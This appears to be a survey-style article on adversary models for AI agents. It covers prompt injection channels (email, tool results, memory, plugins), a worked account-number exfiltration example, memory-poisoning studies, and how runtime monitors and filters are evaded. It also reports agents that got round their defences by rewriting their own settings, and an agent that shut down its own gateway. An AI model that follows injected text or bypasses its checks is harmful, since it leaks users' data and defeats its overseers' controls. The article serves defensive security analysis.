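# Adversary Models for AI Agents and the Upkeep of Versioned Threat Models

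## What an adversary model is and why AI agents need their own

An adversary model describes the attacker a system has to withstand, including what the attacker wants, what the attacker can reach, know and do, and the limits of those powers. Without one, the word "secure" has no definite meaning. For example, a mail server can be safe from a stranger on the network but vulnerable to its own administrator. Bau and Mitchell (2011) argue in *Security Modeling and Analysis* that judging any computer system's security requires knowing how the system behaves, what resources its attackers have and which properties they must not be able to violate.

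Cryptographers have used explicit adversary models since the early 1980s. These models describe attackers who tamper with messages between programs that follow their rules. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses or carries out actions through tools such as email or web access, need a different kind of model because an attacker can change what an agent does by writing something for it to read.

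### The email assistant

An agent works in a loop. The user makes a request, the language model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result returns as text, which the model reads before picking the next action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) writes the choice of action as a ~ f(· | p, T, M). The language model f draws an action a at random, with probabilities that depend on the user's request p, the record T of earlier actions and their results, and the memory M. Memory holds what persists between tasks, such as standing instructions and the user's preferences. The runtime is the ordinary code that assembles the model's context, meaning the text the model reads at each step, and executes the tool calls the model proposes.

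*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes one run of an email assistant that can read its user's inbox, look up her private data, send mail and fetch web pages. The user, Alice, asks for a summary of an email. The assistant looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. The task doesn't require it to contact anyone. But the email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website with the account number added to the end of the address. If the language model follows the instruction, the attacker's server receives the number in the request, without the attacker stealing a password or exploiting a bug in the mail software.

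### Adversary model and threat model

Siu and colleagues describe an attacker's goals, background knowledge and capabilities, and list assumptions about the system. In Alice's case, the attacker's goal is to get her account number, and the main capability is writing emails that the assistant will read. Background knowledge includes whether the attacker knows which tools the assistant has. An assumption might be that the attacker cannot edit the runtime's code. The assumptions matter as much as the capabilities, because an attacker who could edit that code would not need to trick the assistant with an email.

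A small change under any of these headings can reverse a judgement about whether an agent is secure. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant against a fixed set of attacks, and fewer than 1% succeeded. When they let an automated attacker keep revising the emails, the success rate against the same assistant rose to 96.7%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that people who disagree about whether a defence works often assume different attackers.

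Writers use "threat model" to mean different things. Bau and Mitchell use it only for the attacker's resources and access. Linköping University's *Summary of information security lectures* (2022) separates the adversary model, meaning the attacker's attributes, from the threat model and from the assumptions, and calls for a statement of what is out of scope. This separation is worth keeping, because an adversary model is only one part of a threat model. It describes the attacker against whom a security property is judged. The threat model also covers the system's scope, the properties its makers claim, the exclusions and the trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as the point where a stranger's email enters the assistant's context.

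### The Dolev-Yao attacker

The standard example of a formal adversary comes from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). They wanted to know when two people can pass a secret across a network while an attacker actively interferes. The two people use public-key encryption, so anyone can encrypt a message for a user but only that user can decrypt it. The attacker can obtain every message on the network, alter it, replay it or send messages in another user's name. The attacker is also a legitimate user, with whom others may start conversations. But Dolev and Yao assume that the encryption is perfect. The attacker learns nothing from an encrypted text without the right key, and nobody can tamper with the public list of encryption keys.

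These powers are enough to break a protocol that looks secure. Suppose A sends B a secret M, encrypted for B, with the sender's and receiver's names unencrypted. B acknowledges by sending M back, encrypted for A. The attacker Z intercepts the first message, replaces A's name with Z's and passes it on. B follows the protocol and returns M encrypted for Z, who reads it without having to break the encryption.

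One repair is to put the sender's name inside the encrypted text, next to M. Dolev and Yao prove that this version withstands anything their attacker can do. They then add a second layer of encryption around M, and the protocol becomes breakable again, even though the extra layer would seem to make it safer. Z wraps an intercepted reply in a new message to A, and A removes a layer of encryption by answering as the protocol requires. After doing this twice, Z can read M. Dolev and Yao wanted a formal model because intuition is a poor guide to whether such protocols are secure.

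A protocol can be proved secure because the model gives the attacker a short, fixed list of powers. Sundararajan's *Formal modeling of cryptographic protocols* sets out the modern version, in which the attacker is in effect the network. Let X be the set of messages the attacker holds. The attacker can add to X by splitting a pair into its halves, joining two items, encrypting an item with a key already in X, or decrypting an item if X contains the matching key. We write X ⊢ t if some sequence of these steps produces t from X. A protocol keeps t secret if X ⊢ t never holds at any point in any run. There are infinitely many possible attacks, but all of them consist of these few steps, so to prove secrecy it is enough to find a property that every step preserves and that prevents the attacker from deriving t.

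Dolev and Yao found such a property for protocols built only from encryption and decryption. Such a protocol is secure exactly when it meets two conditions. The first message must have at least one layer of encryption, and no participant may apply their own decryption when replying without also applying their own encryption. The toy protocol above fails the second condition because B removes B's layer and adds someone else's. A person or a program can check both conditions without considering any particular attack.

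A proof of this kind covers only the attacker in the model. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) gives the example of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, published in 1978. Analysts had assumed that the attacker fully controlled the network but was an outsider. In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that if the attacker could take part as an ordinary user, the protocol no longer guaranteed each party the other's identity. In Lowe's fix, the responder includes its own identity in the second message. Bau and Mitchell report that an automated check of the model confirmed the fix.

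The Dolev-Yao model also misses some attacks. Halpern and Pucella invent a protocol in which a participant sends out its own secret key one bit at a time, so any eavesdropper who knows the protocol learns the key. A logic built on the Dolev-Yao attacker cannot be used to derive this, because its rules let the attacker take apart and assemble messages but not reason about what the protocol means.

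### Instructions and data in one stream

Dolev and Yao place the attacker in the channel and trust the honest parties at either end to follow the protocol. Internet engineers adopted much the same division. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko, 2020) quotes the guidance they worked from, which assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel and that the machines at either end "have not themselves been compromised". In the toy protocol, B is honest and does only what the protocol specifies. A message asking B for its private key would achieve nothing, because no step in the protocol answers it.

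The email assistant has no such fixed list of answers. The attacker's email can reach Alice unaltered, over an encrypted connection and from the attacker's genuine address, and still cause the leak once the language model reads it. This attack involves none of the interception, alteration or forgery that the Dolev-Yao model covers.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. Databases once had a similar weakness: an attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers can now send the command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as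 one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Training a model to give priority to its real instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that any such measure will prevent them completely.

Attacks that exploit this have been called prompt injection since 2022. In direct prompt injection, the hostile text is in the user's own turn, as when a user tries to override the operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in something the agent reads while working, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Alice's case is also indirect. She is the person to protect, and the attacker is whoever writes to her.

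Hostile text can mislead an agent with a false claim as well as with a command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider an email that requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed prior authorisation, and tested whether two widely used injection detectors could tell the versions apart. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ignoring all such claims would not help, because some approvals are real and the user wants the agent to act on them. The adversary model must therefore assume that the attacker controls the entire content of the email, because a model that only lets the attacker insert commands leaves out false approvals.

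One way to prove something about a component this unpredictable is to keep Dolev and Yao's method but change what the attacker is assumed to control. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), the adversary controls all outside content and can make the language model propose any action, but cannot forge a digital signature. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, also give the attacker complete control of the agent's behaviour, and argue that a defence that survives total compromise gains nothing from evidence that compromise is difficult. Assuming total control ignores a well-trained model's ability to resist some attacks, but it means the security argument does not have to be redone each time someone finds a new way to phrase an injection. *AgentRFC* (2026) instead extends the network attacker to the protocols through which agents reach tools and one another.

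### The confused deputy

Even a fully hijacked language model produces only text. That text does harm because the program around the model has the authority to act on it, and people could misuse a program's authority long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code, could write a debugging report to any file the user named. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging report, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing records.

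Each check had worked as designed. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the system that installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy is the capability, a single reference that both names a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the report file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the report. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

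The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. Alice has given it access to her account number and to the web. The attacker has access to neither, but can use both through the injected instruction. *Kairos* (2026) points out that an agent that follows injected instructions can serve the attacker without exceeding its granted authority. A check that covers only whether the assistant may fetch web pages will therefore allow the attack.

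Hardy's compiler behaved the same way every time. Baig and colleagues call an agent a "stochastic deputy", meaning that it holds more authority than a request needs, nothing guarantees how it will choose among its powers, and it receives instructions mixed with data. They argue that the classical remedies depend on the deputy being able to keep track of whose authority it is using. They propose taking the choice away, which is similar to Hardy's own proposal. They studied a service that holds many customers' data, where the agent names the customer whose records it wants. An ordinary permission check on that name stopped none of the agent's 26 attempts to read other customers' records, because its credentials covered those customers too. They then removed the name from the tool, so that no call could ask for another customer's records. This defence rested on the assumption that the agent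 could not change the setting that recorded which customer it was serving. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent got round the defence by rewriting that setting.

Common software for building agents leaves developers to solve the deputy's problem. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent ought to make a particular call with a particular recipient or amount. In a test with a simulated merchant account, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker.

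Mellafe Zuvic describes the attacker as someone who controls "content, not code", and therefore places the runtime and the tools inside the trust boundary and the language model outside it. In the email assistant, the most important boundary is therefore between the model's proposed action and the runtime that would execute it. The trusted computing base, which is everything behind that boundary that has to work correctly, is ordinary software that people can inspect and test.

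### An adversary model for the email assistant

*Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, uses an adversary model that applies to the assistant with little change. The attacker writes the content of untrusted sources, knows how the defence works and sees only effects that reach the outside world. For Alice's request for a summary, with the language model counted as on the attacker's side, the adversary model is as follows.

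| Part | The email assistant |
|---|---|
| Goal | To learn Alice's account number. |
| Access | The attacker writes the full text of any email sent to Alice from the attacker's address, and of any page on the attacker's website. |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the assistant's design, tools and defences, and sees the mail and web requests that reach the attacker, but not the model's context. |
| Power over the model | Once the language model has read the attacker's text, it may propose any tool call, with any data in its context. |
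| Limits | The attacker cannot change Alice's request, the model's weights, the standing instructions, the runtime or the tools, and cannot break encryption. |
| Breach | An email or web request that reaches the attacker reveals something about the account number. |

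## What the attacker can reach, know and observe

In the adversary model for the email assistant, the attacker can get text they control into the language model's context in two ways, through an email or a web page. Such paths are called injection channels, and most agents have more than two. *LivePI* (2026), which tests agents against indirect prompt injection, adds group chats, local files, responses from online services, material in code repositories and executable files. Agent software labels each part of the context as system, user or tool text, but as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, only those labels keep the parts apart.

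The channels differ in who can write to them, when the agent reads them, and whether the written content still affects the agent after the session. The runtime clears the context when a session ends.

### Text the agent reads during a task

Email and web pages are the easiest channels for an attacker to use. Anyone who knows Alice's address can email her, and anyone can publish a web page, although an agent needs a reason to open it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists the kinds of agent that open web pages: browsing agents that click through sites, chatbots that search the web, and narrow programs that extract product data from shop listings. The attacker's text stops affecting the agent when the session ends, unless the agent saves something from it.

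The threat model for Apache Magpie (2026), a set of agent skills and tools for open-source maintainers, lists each input, who controls it and how far to trust it. All mail is untrusted, and a message that appears to come from a project member carries no authority. The threat model for OpenClaw (2026), an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps, also covers email and fetched pages, as well as an attacker who impersonates an approved sender. If Alice's assistant treated mail from her bank differently from mail from strangers, its adversary model would need to include an attacker who impersonates the bank.

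A tool result is what a call returns, such as a search result or a calendar entry. The service's operator can write to it, and often its users can too. Dongol points out that a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations is not a trusted source. Apache Magpie treats the text of a GitHub response as untrusted even over an encrypted, verified connection, because the connection establishes only that the response came from GitHub, and the text may be a stranger's comment. *RAISED* (2026), a method for training models to resist injection, treats tool results as the only part of the context that comes from outside the trust boundary. It doesn't train the model to ignore every instruction in them, because a genuine result may tell the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox.

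Some tools give the attacker more power than an email does. The attacker has to finish an email before the assistant reads it, but an attacker who runs a search engine that the assistant uses sees the query, which may contain Alice's data, before choosing the reply. Dongol therefore leaves such tools out of the proofs.

When several agents share a job, each one's output becomes another's input. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives every agent a trust boundary that specifies which other agents may message it. This controls who can send a message but not what the sender has read. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models unpack and run a malicious program. Of these, 94.4% did so when the request was in the prompt, 83.3% when it was in a document planted in the agent's knowledge base, and all of them when it came from another agent.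 Some models refused the commands from the other sources but ran them when another agent sent them. The tests date from July 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But an adversary model that treats messages between agents as trusted leaves out the channel that worked best in this experiment. Apache Magpie counts other models' output as untrusted, while Dongol excludes multi-agent systems.

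### Text that stays with the agent

Before a task begins, the runtime puts a list of tools and their descriptions into the context. Whoever supplies a tool writes its description, and the model reads it in every session until someone removes the tool. Published threat models disagree about this channel. *RAISED* in effect treats the list as trusted, and Dongol excludes poisoned tools. OpenClaw includes outside suppliers that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. Apache Magpie disclaims any defence against a malicious supplier that a user has connected.

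Memory is harder to classify because the agent itself writes to it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, describe three ways outside text can enter memory. The agent may save something as the user's preference, save a summary of a conversation or tool result, or keep a cache of retrieved documents and recent habits. It reads the stored text when planning later tasks, perhaps long after the attacker has gone.

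Threat models that include memory start the attack at different points. *Bad Memory* (2026) begins with the injection already in the agent's memory files and leaves open how it got there. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) likewise begins with memory and skills that are already poisoned. Their results can show how much harm a bad entry does, but not how hard it is to create one. Xu and colleagues include the step of writing the entry into memory.

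Files in a code repository can have a similar effect. Coding agents read files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md for instructions on working in a project. *Bad Memory* observes that agents follow these files as if the user had written them, although people often copy them from strangers. Apache Magpie trusts configuration that entered the project through a reviewed change, but not files in a repository that the user has merely opened. Its adversary model includes a hostile repository whose owner can commit any file, including one where the software expects configuration. Opening that repository must not be enough to install the attacker's code.

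Plugins, which many agent frameworks call skills, give the attacker the most access. A skill can combine instructions for the model with programs that run on the user's machine, so its author may not need to trick the model. The attacker can publish a malicious skill, or take over a popular one and push an update. OpenClaw's threat model includes both attacks, and rates credential theft by a skill as a critical risk because skills run with the agent's privileges. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026) cites an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed skills. Many of these may be honest mistakes, but an attacker can still exploit them.

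An attacker can also use a short-lived channel to reach a lasting one. MITRE (2026), which maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an attack on OpenClaw that began with an indirect prompt injection. The agent ran a script that added instructions to its future system prompts, and the attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server. A threat model that covers email but treats stored instructions as trusted would miss most of this attack.

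### Two capability profiles and their experiments

Deng and colleagues define three attackers. The external content attacker writes web pages, files or service responses and has no other access. The supply-chain attacker distributes malicious plugins or compromises the places that host them, and may be able to run code when the agent starts. The malicious tenant is an authorised user of a shared installation who tries to reach other users' memory or run system commands. None of the three can see the model's internal computations, get past the host's cryptographic authentication, or compromise the trusted computing base, which here includes the agent's kernel, the operating system and the model's weights.

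The adversary in *From Storage to Steering* most resembles the external content attacker, but its profile also covers what it can leave in the agent's memory. It can have a short, ordinary conversation with the agent or supply text for it to process, and can word that text so that the agent stores it as a preference or rule. It cannot edit the memory database, the system prompt or the tools, and it cannot supply malicious tools. A poisoned plugin is therefore out of scope, although it counts as an attack in Deng and colleagues' model. Deng and colleagues' attackers want data, privileges or influence over the agent's decisions, whereas *From Storage to Steering* counts an attack as successful only if it changes which tools the agent calls or in what order.

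Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. For each framework, they chose 36 real tools and paired each with a copy labelled as risky. They had the agent store a preference for the risky copy, cleared the conversation, set an ordinary task and recorded which tool the agent called. The agents never chose the risky copy when they had no stored preference or a harmless one, but chose it in 97.2% to 100% of trials with the planted preference. A planted preference for a faster workflow made the agents skip or reorder safety steps, such as checking a payment before making it, in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials.

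These effects were hard to remove. The preference for risky tools still worked in every trial after more than 30 rounds of interaction. When the user told the agent to go back to the safe tools, it later returned to the risky ones every time because the stored entry was still there. Placing the entry among 100 harmless ones left the success rate between 91.7% and 100%. Saving a summary instead of the original text helped more, since the planted preference survived in only 61% to 64% of trials, but the agent followed it whenever it survived.

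Xu and colleagues then stored the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and told the model that the rules took priority. In LangChain, the attack's success rate fell to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude, but only to 63.9% for Gemini. In LlamaIndex, it fell to 5.6% for GPT-5 mini and 58.3% for Claude, but stayed at 100% for Gemini. This defence depends on the model putting the rules above the preferences, which the models often failed to do.

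The experiments are better evidence of what a stored preference does than of how easily an outsider can plant one. In Xu and colleagues' published transcripts, the user's own turn contains the request to store the preference, and the agent's base prompt tells it to follow stored preferences. An attacker who can only email Alice must first get the assistant to treat the attacker's words as hers. The main results don't measure how often that would work.

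Deng and colleagues report a single demonstration of each attack on OpenClaw and give no success rates. A web page made to look like a security notice got the agent to print a fixed phrase instead of doing the user's task. A rule planted in the agent's memory file made it refuse a harmless request for a C++ program in a later session. Another attack got the agent to create a fake weather skill whose description gave it priority over the real one, so an ordinary weather question returned the attacker's text. In another attack, the agent assembled a script through a series of innocent-looking file edits. Running the script used up the machine's processing power and disconnected the agent.

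These cases show that the attacks are possible, at least on the installation tested, but they fit the three profiles loosely. The attacker behind the weather skill never distributed a plugin, yet gained the foothold of a supply-chain attacker. A threat model that lists attackers separately should therefore also state how one can gain the powers of another. A fifth case had no attacker. A user asked the agent to eliminate a suspicious address, "with no need for confirmation", and the agent then shut down its own gateway, the program that connects it to the user.

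### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker can send inputs and see some of the results, but knows nothing of the system's internals. Lupinacci and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who has no access to the model's weights or to the method that selects documents from the knowledge base. An attacker with full knowledge also has the weights, and can compute how a change in wording would shift the model's output. The attacker targeting the email assistant is between these two, and knows the assistant's design, tools and defences but not the weights or what is in Alice's context.

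Attackers can easily gain partial knowledge of an agent. OpenClaw lists asking the agent what tools it has as one method, and rates the risk as low because the tools are mostly documented. Attackers can also trick an agent into revealing its system prompt, which Deng and colleagues describe as a blueprint for getting past its safeguards. If the agent uses an open-weight model, anyone can download a copy and practise on it, so the developer can't assume that attackers have only black-box access to the model.

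A defence should be judged against an attacker who knows how it works. OpenClaw's skill marketplace has a filter that searches a skill's name, summary and file paths for suspicious terms such as "malware" and "password", but does not analyse the code. The project's threat model lists the terms and rates the filter as easy to bypass. A test using skills written by people who had not seen the list would make the filter look much more effective than it is.

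Keeping the list secret would only slow an attacker down. The testers in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* took attacks that had failed in early rounds and kept revising them to get around the target's instructions. The same kind of revision worked against Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant. Dongol assumes a stronger attacker, who can choose which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it, so a proof does not depend on the attacker's ignorance of the model.

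This standard is stricter than many real attacks require. Someone who hides an instruction on a public web page may not know which agents will read it, let alone how they are defended. A filter that stops only careless attackers still has some value, as long as its makers don't claim that it stops careful ones too.

Knowledge of the target also matters, because an attacker who knows that a secret exists can ask for it by name. Apache Magpie explicitly disclaims defence against a targeted prompt-injection attacker who knows that the project's files contain a secret. In Alice's case, the attacker has to know or guess that the assistant can look up an account number.

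### What the attacker observes

To learn the account number, the attacker must see something that depends on it. The simplest assumption is that the attacker sees only the emails and web requests that reach the attacker's own mailbox and server. These can include requests that the assistant did not deliberately send. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a case in which the user's client loads an image through an approved Teams address, which forwards the request to the attacker. A list of approved sites would not stop this, because the Teams address is on the list. Dongol therefore requires that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can see, and gives loading an image as an example of a violation.

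Other attackers monitor public sources. One of Apache Magpie's adversaries is a contributor who reads a project's public code and discussions for signs of a vulnerability that the maintainers haven't announced. An agent may reveal the vulnerability just by putting the word "security" in the title of a proposed fix. The fix itself can also reveal the flaw, a risk that the project accepts because it has to publish the code.

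An attacker can learn a secret from refusals and missing messages, even if no message they receive contains it. Suppose the runtime blocks any outgoing email that includes Alice's account number. If an attacker gets the assistant to email them a series of guesses, they can identify the number by noticing which guess never arrives. An error message would reveal it more directly.

An attacker can also learn from timing. OpenClaw considers an attacker who sends test messages and studies the response patterns to find out which accounts an AI runs, and it suggests randomising response times. The harm there is small, but timing can also depend on private data, for example when a reply goes out sooner because a check on that data succeeded. Dongol defines three formal levels of observation to separate these cases. An informal threat model should at least specify whether the attacker can see delays,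 refusals and errors. An assistant that automatically answers strangers reveals far more of these than one that reports only to Alice.

### Limits that deployments break

Adversary models also list what the attacker cannot do. They commonly assume that the attacker cannot access the weights, forge signatures or change the runtime. *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, for example, assumes that the attacker cannot modify the model's parameters or the software around it. These assumptions fail to different degrees in real deployments.

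The limit on changing weights is reasonable for an assistant that uses a fixed model from a commercial provider, but not for agents that train themselves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, study agents that update their own weights, memory, tools or structure without a person approving each step. An attacker who influences what such an agent experiences can influence its later versions without direct access to the weights. In Hermes, one of the two frameworks they examined, all 40 of their test attacks persisted. Lin and colleagues argue that a defence can't rely on any part of a fully self-modifying agent staying fixed, because the agent may rewrite its own checks.

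An adversary model can correctly assume that forging a digital signature is impractical, but this doesn't stop an attacker if the installation accepts unsigned code. Deng and colleagues note that OpenClaw's users can turn off signature verification for plugins. Apache Magpie signs its source releases but not the copies that people install through a marketplace. With another of its installation methods, the agent follows written instructions to check that the version label still points to the expected code, and no code enforces the check.

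The limit on changing the runtime is the easiest to break, because many agents can write to the files that configure them. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a case in which an injection in a source file makes the agent change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have denied. The attacker never changes the runtime directly, so the limit holds as written, but the protection is gone. Baig and colleagues' agent bypassed its defence in much the same way. The agent that shut down its own gateway had also tried to rewrite OpenClaw's configuration, and failed only because the file was outside the folder it could write to.

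Apache Magpie treats every file the agent can write as untrusted input to the programs that enforce its rules. For one of those programs, it keeps the policy file in a folder the agent cannot write to. If a project keeps the policy inside its repository instead, blocking the agent's editing tools is not enough, because the agent can still change the file with a shell command. A usable limit on the attacker therefore has to state that neither the attacker nor an agent following the attacker's text can change the runtime.

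The email assistant's adversary model needs a similar correction if the assistant can save memories. In that model, the attacker cannot change the standing instructions, but the assistant could store part of an email as one of Alice's preferences and follow it in later tasks. Either the runtime must prevent such writes or the model must include changing those instructions among the attacker's capabilities. The table lists what the attacker needs to use each channel and what the attacker can gain from it.

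| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | Does the effect outlast the session? | Power beyond steering the current task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and web pages | Any sender or page owner | When a task calls for it | Only if the agent saves something | None by itself |
| Tool results | The service's operator, and often its users | After a call | Only if the agent saves something | An operator can see the query before choosing the reply |
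| Messages from other agents | The sending agent, and whoever wrote what it read | When another agent passes on work | Only if an agent saves something | The request may get more trust than a stranger's would |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | At the start of each session | Yes, until someone removes the tool | Influence over which tool the model picks |
| Stored memory | The agent, using text it has read | When it plans later tasks | Yes, until someone deletes the entry | Control over later tasks without further contact |
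| Repository files and configuration | Anyone who can commit to the repository, or whose files the user copies | When it works in the repository | Yes, while the file remains | Possible changes to the agent's settings |
| Installed plugins | The publisher, or anyone who compromises an update | At start-up and during use | Yes, until someone removes the plugin | Code that runs with the agent's privileges |

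## Which components are trusted

Every limit on the attacker is also an assumption about the system. Assuming that the attacker cannot change the runtime, for example, means assuming that the runtime resists such changes. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on the component, which may still have many bugs.

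Most designs for securing agents are built around a runtime monitor, which is code outside the language model that allows or denies each tool call. *Kairos* repeats the three classical requirements for such a monitor: nobody can tamper with it, every action passes through it, and it is small enough to check. Each component added to the trusted base makes the last requirement harder to meet.

Some failures do more damage than others. In *CONTINUITY*, a root key authorises whole tasks, and an attacker who obtains it defeats every guarantee that depends on it. An attacker who obtains the key of a single processing stage can impersonate that stage but must still get past the other checks.

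### Candidates for the trusted base

Most designs trust the user, whose request is the agent's main evidence of what it should do. *Trident* leaves out direct prompt injection for this reason. Baig and colleagues include it, because in a service with many customers, one customer may want another's data. Even an honest user's message can contain someone else's words, such as a stranger's email pasted into the chat. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, therefore relies on a channel that separates what the user typed from what they pasted.

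Users also approve actions, and *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, counts the approver as part of the trusted base. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated a fully compromised model that kept asking a human reviewer for approval. Without a monitor, severe actions went through in every episode. They still went through in 92.6% of episodes when the reviewer never tired, because each request had a small chance of being approved by mistake. The reviewer was a formula, so these percentages don't measure real people. But any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes is likely to approve a severe action eventually if the model can keep asking without limit.

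*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights and the system prompt in the trusted base, yet describes the model as an untrusted code generator. These statements are compatible because trusting the weights and prompt only means assuming that attackers can't tamper with them. An attacker who can't edit the system prompt may still get the model to ignore it. Baig and colleagues, whose customers were hotels, told some agents never to retrieve another hotel's data. None did in 33 trials with a plausible request, but the upper confidence bound on the retrieval rate was still 10%, and the result applies only to the models tested.

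A monitor also depends on the software around it. *AGATE* (2026) leaves most of the runtime out of its trusted base, but still needs the runtime to intercept tool calls and deliver genuine approvals. In *Agenra* (2026), the monitor's core functions have machine-checked proofs, but the code that translates policies for it and the compiler that builds it remain trusted. Dongol's proofs also depend on seven assumptions about the deployment.

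Monitors vary widely in how many attacks they stop. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 attack variants on four monitors. A list of allowed tools let 27 through, simple checks on the arguments 18, stricter checks 6, and a monitor that tied permissions to the task 1. Some monitors contain language models. *AgentKernel* (2026) has two model-based classifiers in its trusted base and lists this among its limitations.

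*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) leaves most tools outside the trusted base, whereas *Trident* assumes that they work as specified. *Agenra* points out that even a trusted tool can return text that an attacker wrote.

Metadata, such as a sender's address, is harder to classify. *Trident* trusts the mail server to record the address accurately, but an attacker can still influence which address the assistant sees. If Alice's assistant searches the text of her messages, the attacker's wording affects which email comes back. The design therefore treats an address from such a search as untrusted at first.

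The model provider is easy to overlook. If Alice's assistant uses a hosted model, the runtime sends the provider everything the model reads, including her account number. *Kairos* does not trust the model, but it does trust the company that runs it. It treats the connection to the provider as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker.

The most important choice is how far to trust the language model, because it reads the attacker's text and proposes the actions. Published positions range from trusting the model to assuming the attacker controls it completely, with intermediate labels such as Apache Magpie's "semi-trusted executor."

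### A trusted model behind a filter

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places the model, the runtime and its own filter in the trusted base. The filter checks outside text before the agent reads it, first with fixed rules and then with a language model. A slower component writes new rules when an attack gets through. Liang and colleagues know that injected text can mislead the model, so by "trusted" they presumably mean only that nobody has tampered with it.

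This position does not allow a proof of what the agent will do, because nothing in the design limits how the model responds to hostile text that passes the filter. The evidence is therefore experimental. On a subset of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, attacks succeeded against five undefended agents in 6.8% to 16.8% of cases. With the filter, the rate was 0.4% for one agent and zero for the others.

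The filter did much worse on new kinds of attack, which succeeded in 77% to 79.5% of cases against three agents. Four automatically written rules brought this down to about 39%. Liang and colleagues then let an attacker read those rules and try up to five times to rewrite each blocked text. The attacker got 38 of 113 past the filter. Another update caught all 38, but the filter then blocked 2.0% of harmless texts, up from 0.4%.

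The filter adds little overhead and blocked none of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, but on another benchmark it wrongly blocked 12.9% to 19.4% of harmless cases. If the filter crashes or times out, the text goes through unchecked so that the agent stays responsive. A single missed email could be enough for the attack on Alice to succeed, because no later check stops the assistant from fetching the attacker's page.

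In the experiments, the agent and the filter used the same underlying model, so a weakness in that model could affect both. Liang and colleagues tried nine models with one agent, and attacks succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases with each model. This suggests that the filter doesn't need a particular model, but the tests may have missed a weakness.

### Untrusted models and trusted sources

*Trident* divides the work among three language models and trusts none of them. One plans actions but never reads raw text from untrusted sources. Another reads that text but cannot call tools. The third writes the rules for the task from the user's request, before any model reads untrusted text. The trusted base is the monitor, the approval interface and a root policy that an administrator writes in advance. The design also relies on declared metadata and on sources that no attacker can write to, such as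 a company's own vendor records.

This supports two machine-checked theorems. The first is that every tool call that runs satisfies the root policy, whatever the models propose or the user approves. The second limits how far untrusted text can steer the plan. The planner learns about such text only through answers with a fixed set of possible values. A choice among n values costs log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer costs one bit. The monitor charges these answers to a budget of β bits, and charges reports of success or failure to a second budget of σ bits. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay fixed, the attacker can produce at most

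2^(β+σ)

different sequences of observable steps. With both budgets at zero, nothing the attacker writes changes the sequence.

The second theorem is much weaker when the budgets are large enough for the agent to do its work. *Trident* suggests setting them from attack-free runs, which gave 39 to 88 bits for answers and 10 to 23 bits for success and failure, depending on the model. Even 39 and 10 bits would allow 2^49 sequences, or more than 500 trillion. A single bit can cause harm if it selects a harmful action that the policy permits. The budgets in the main experiments were too large to have an effect, so the other safeguards produced those results.

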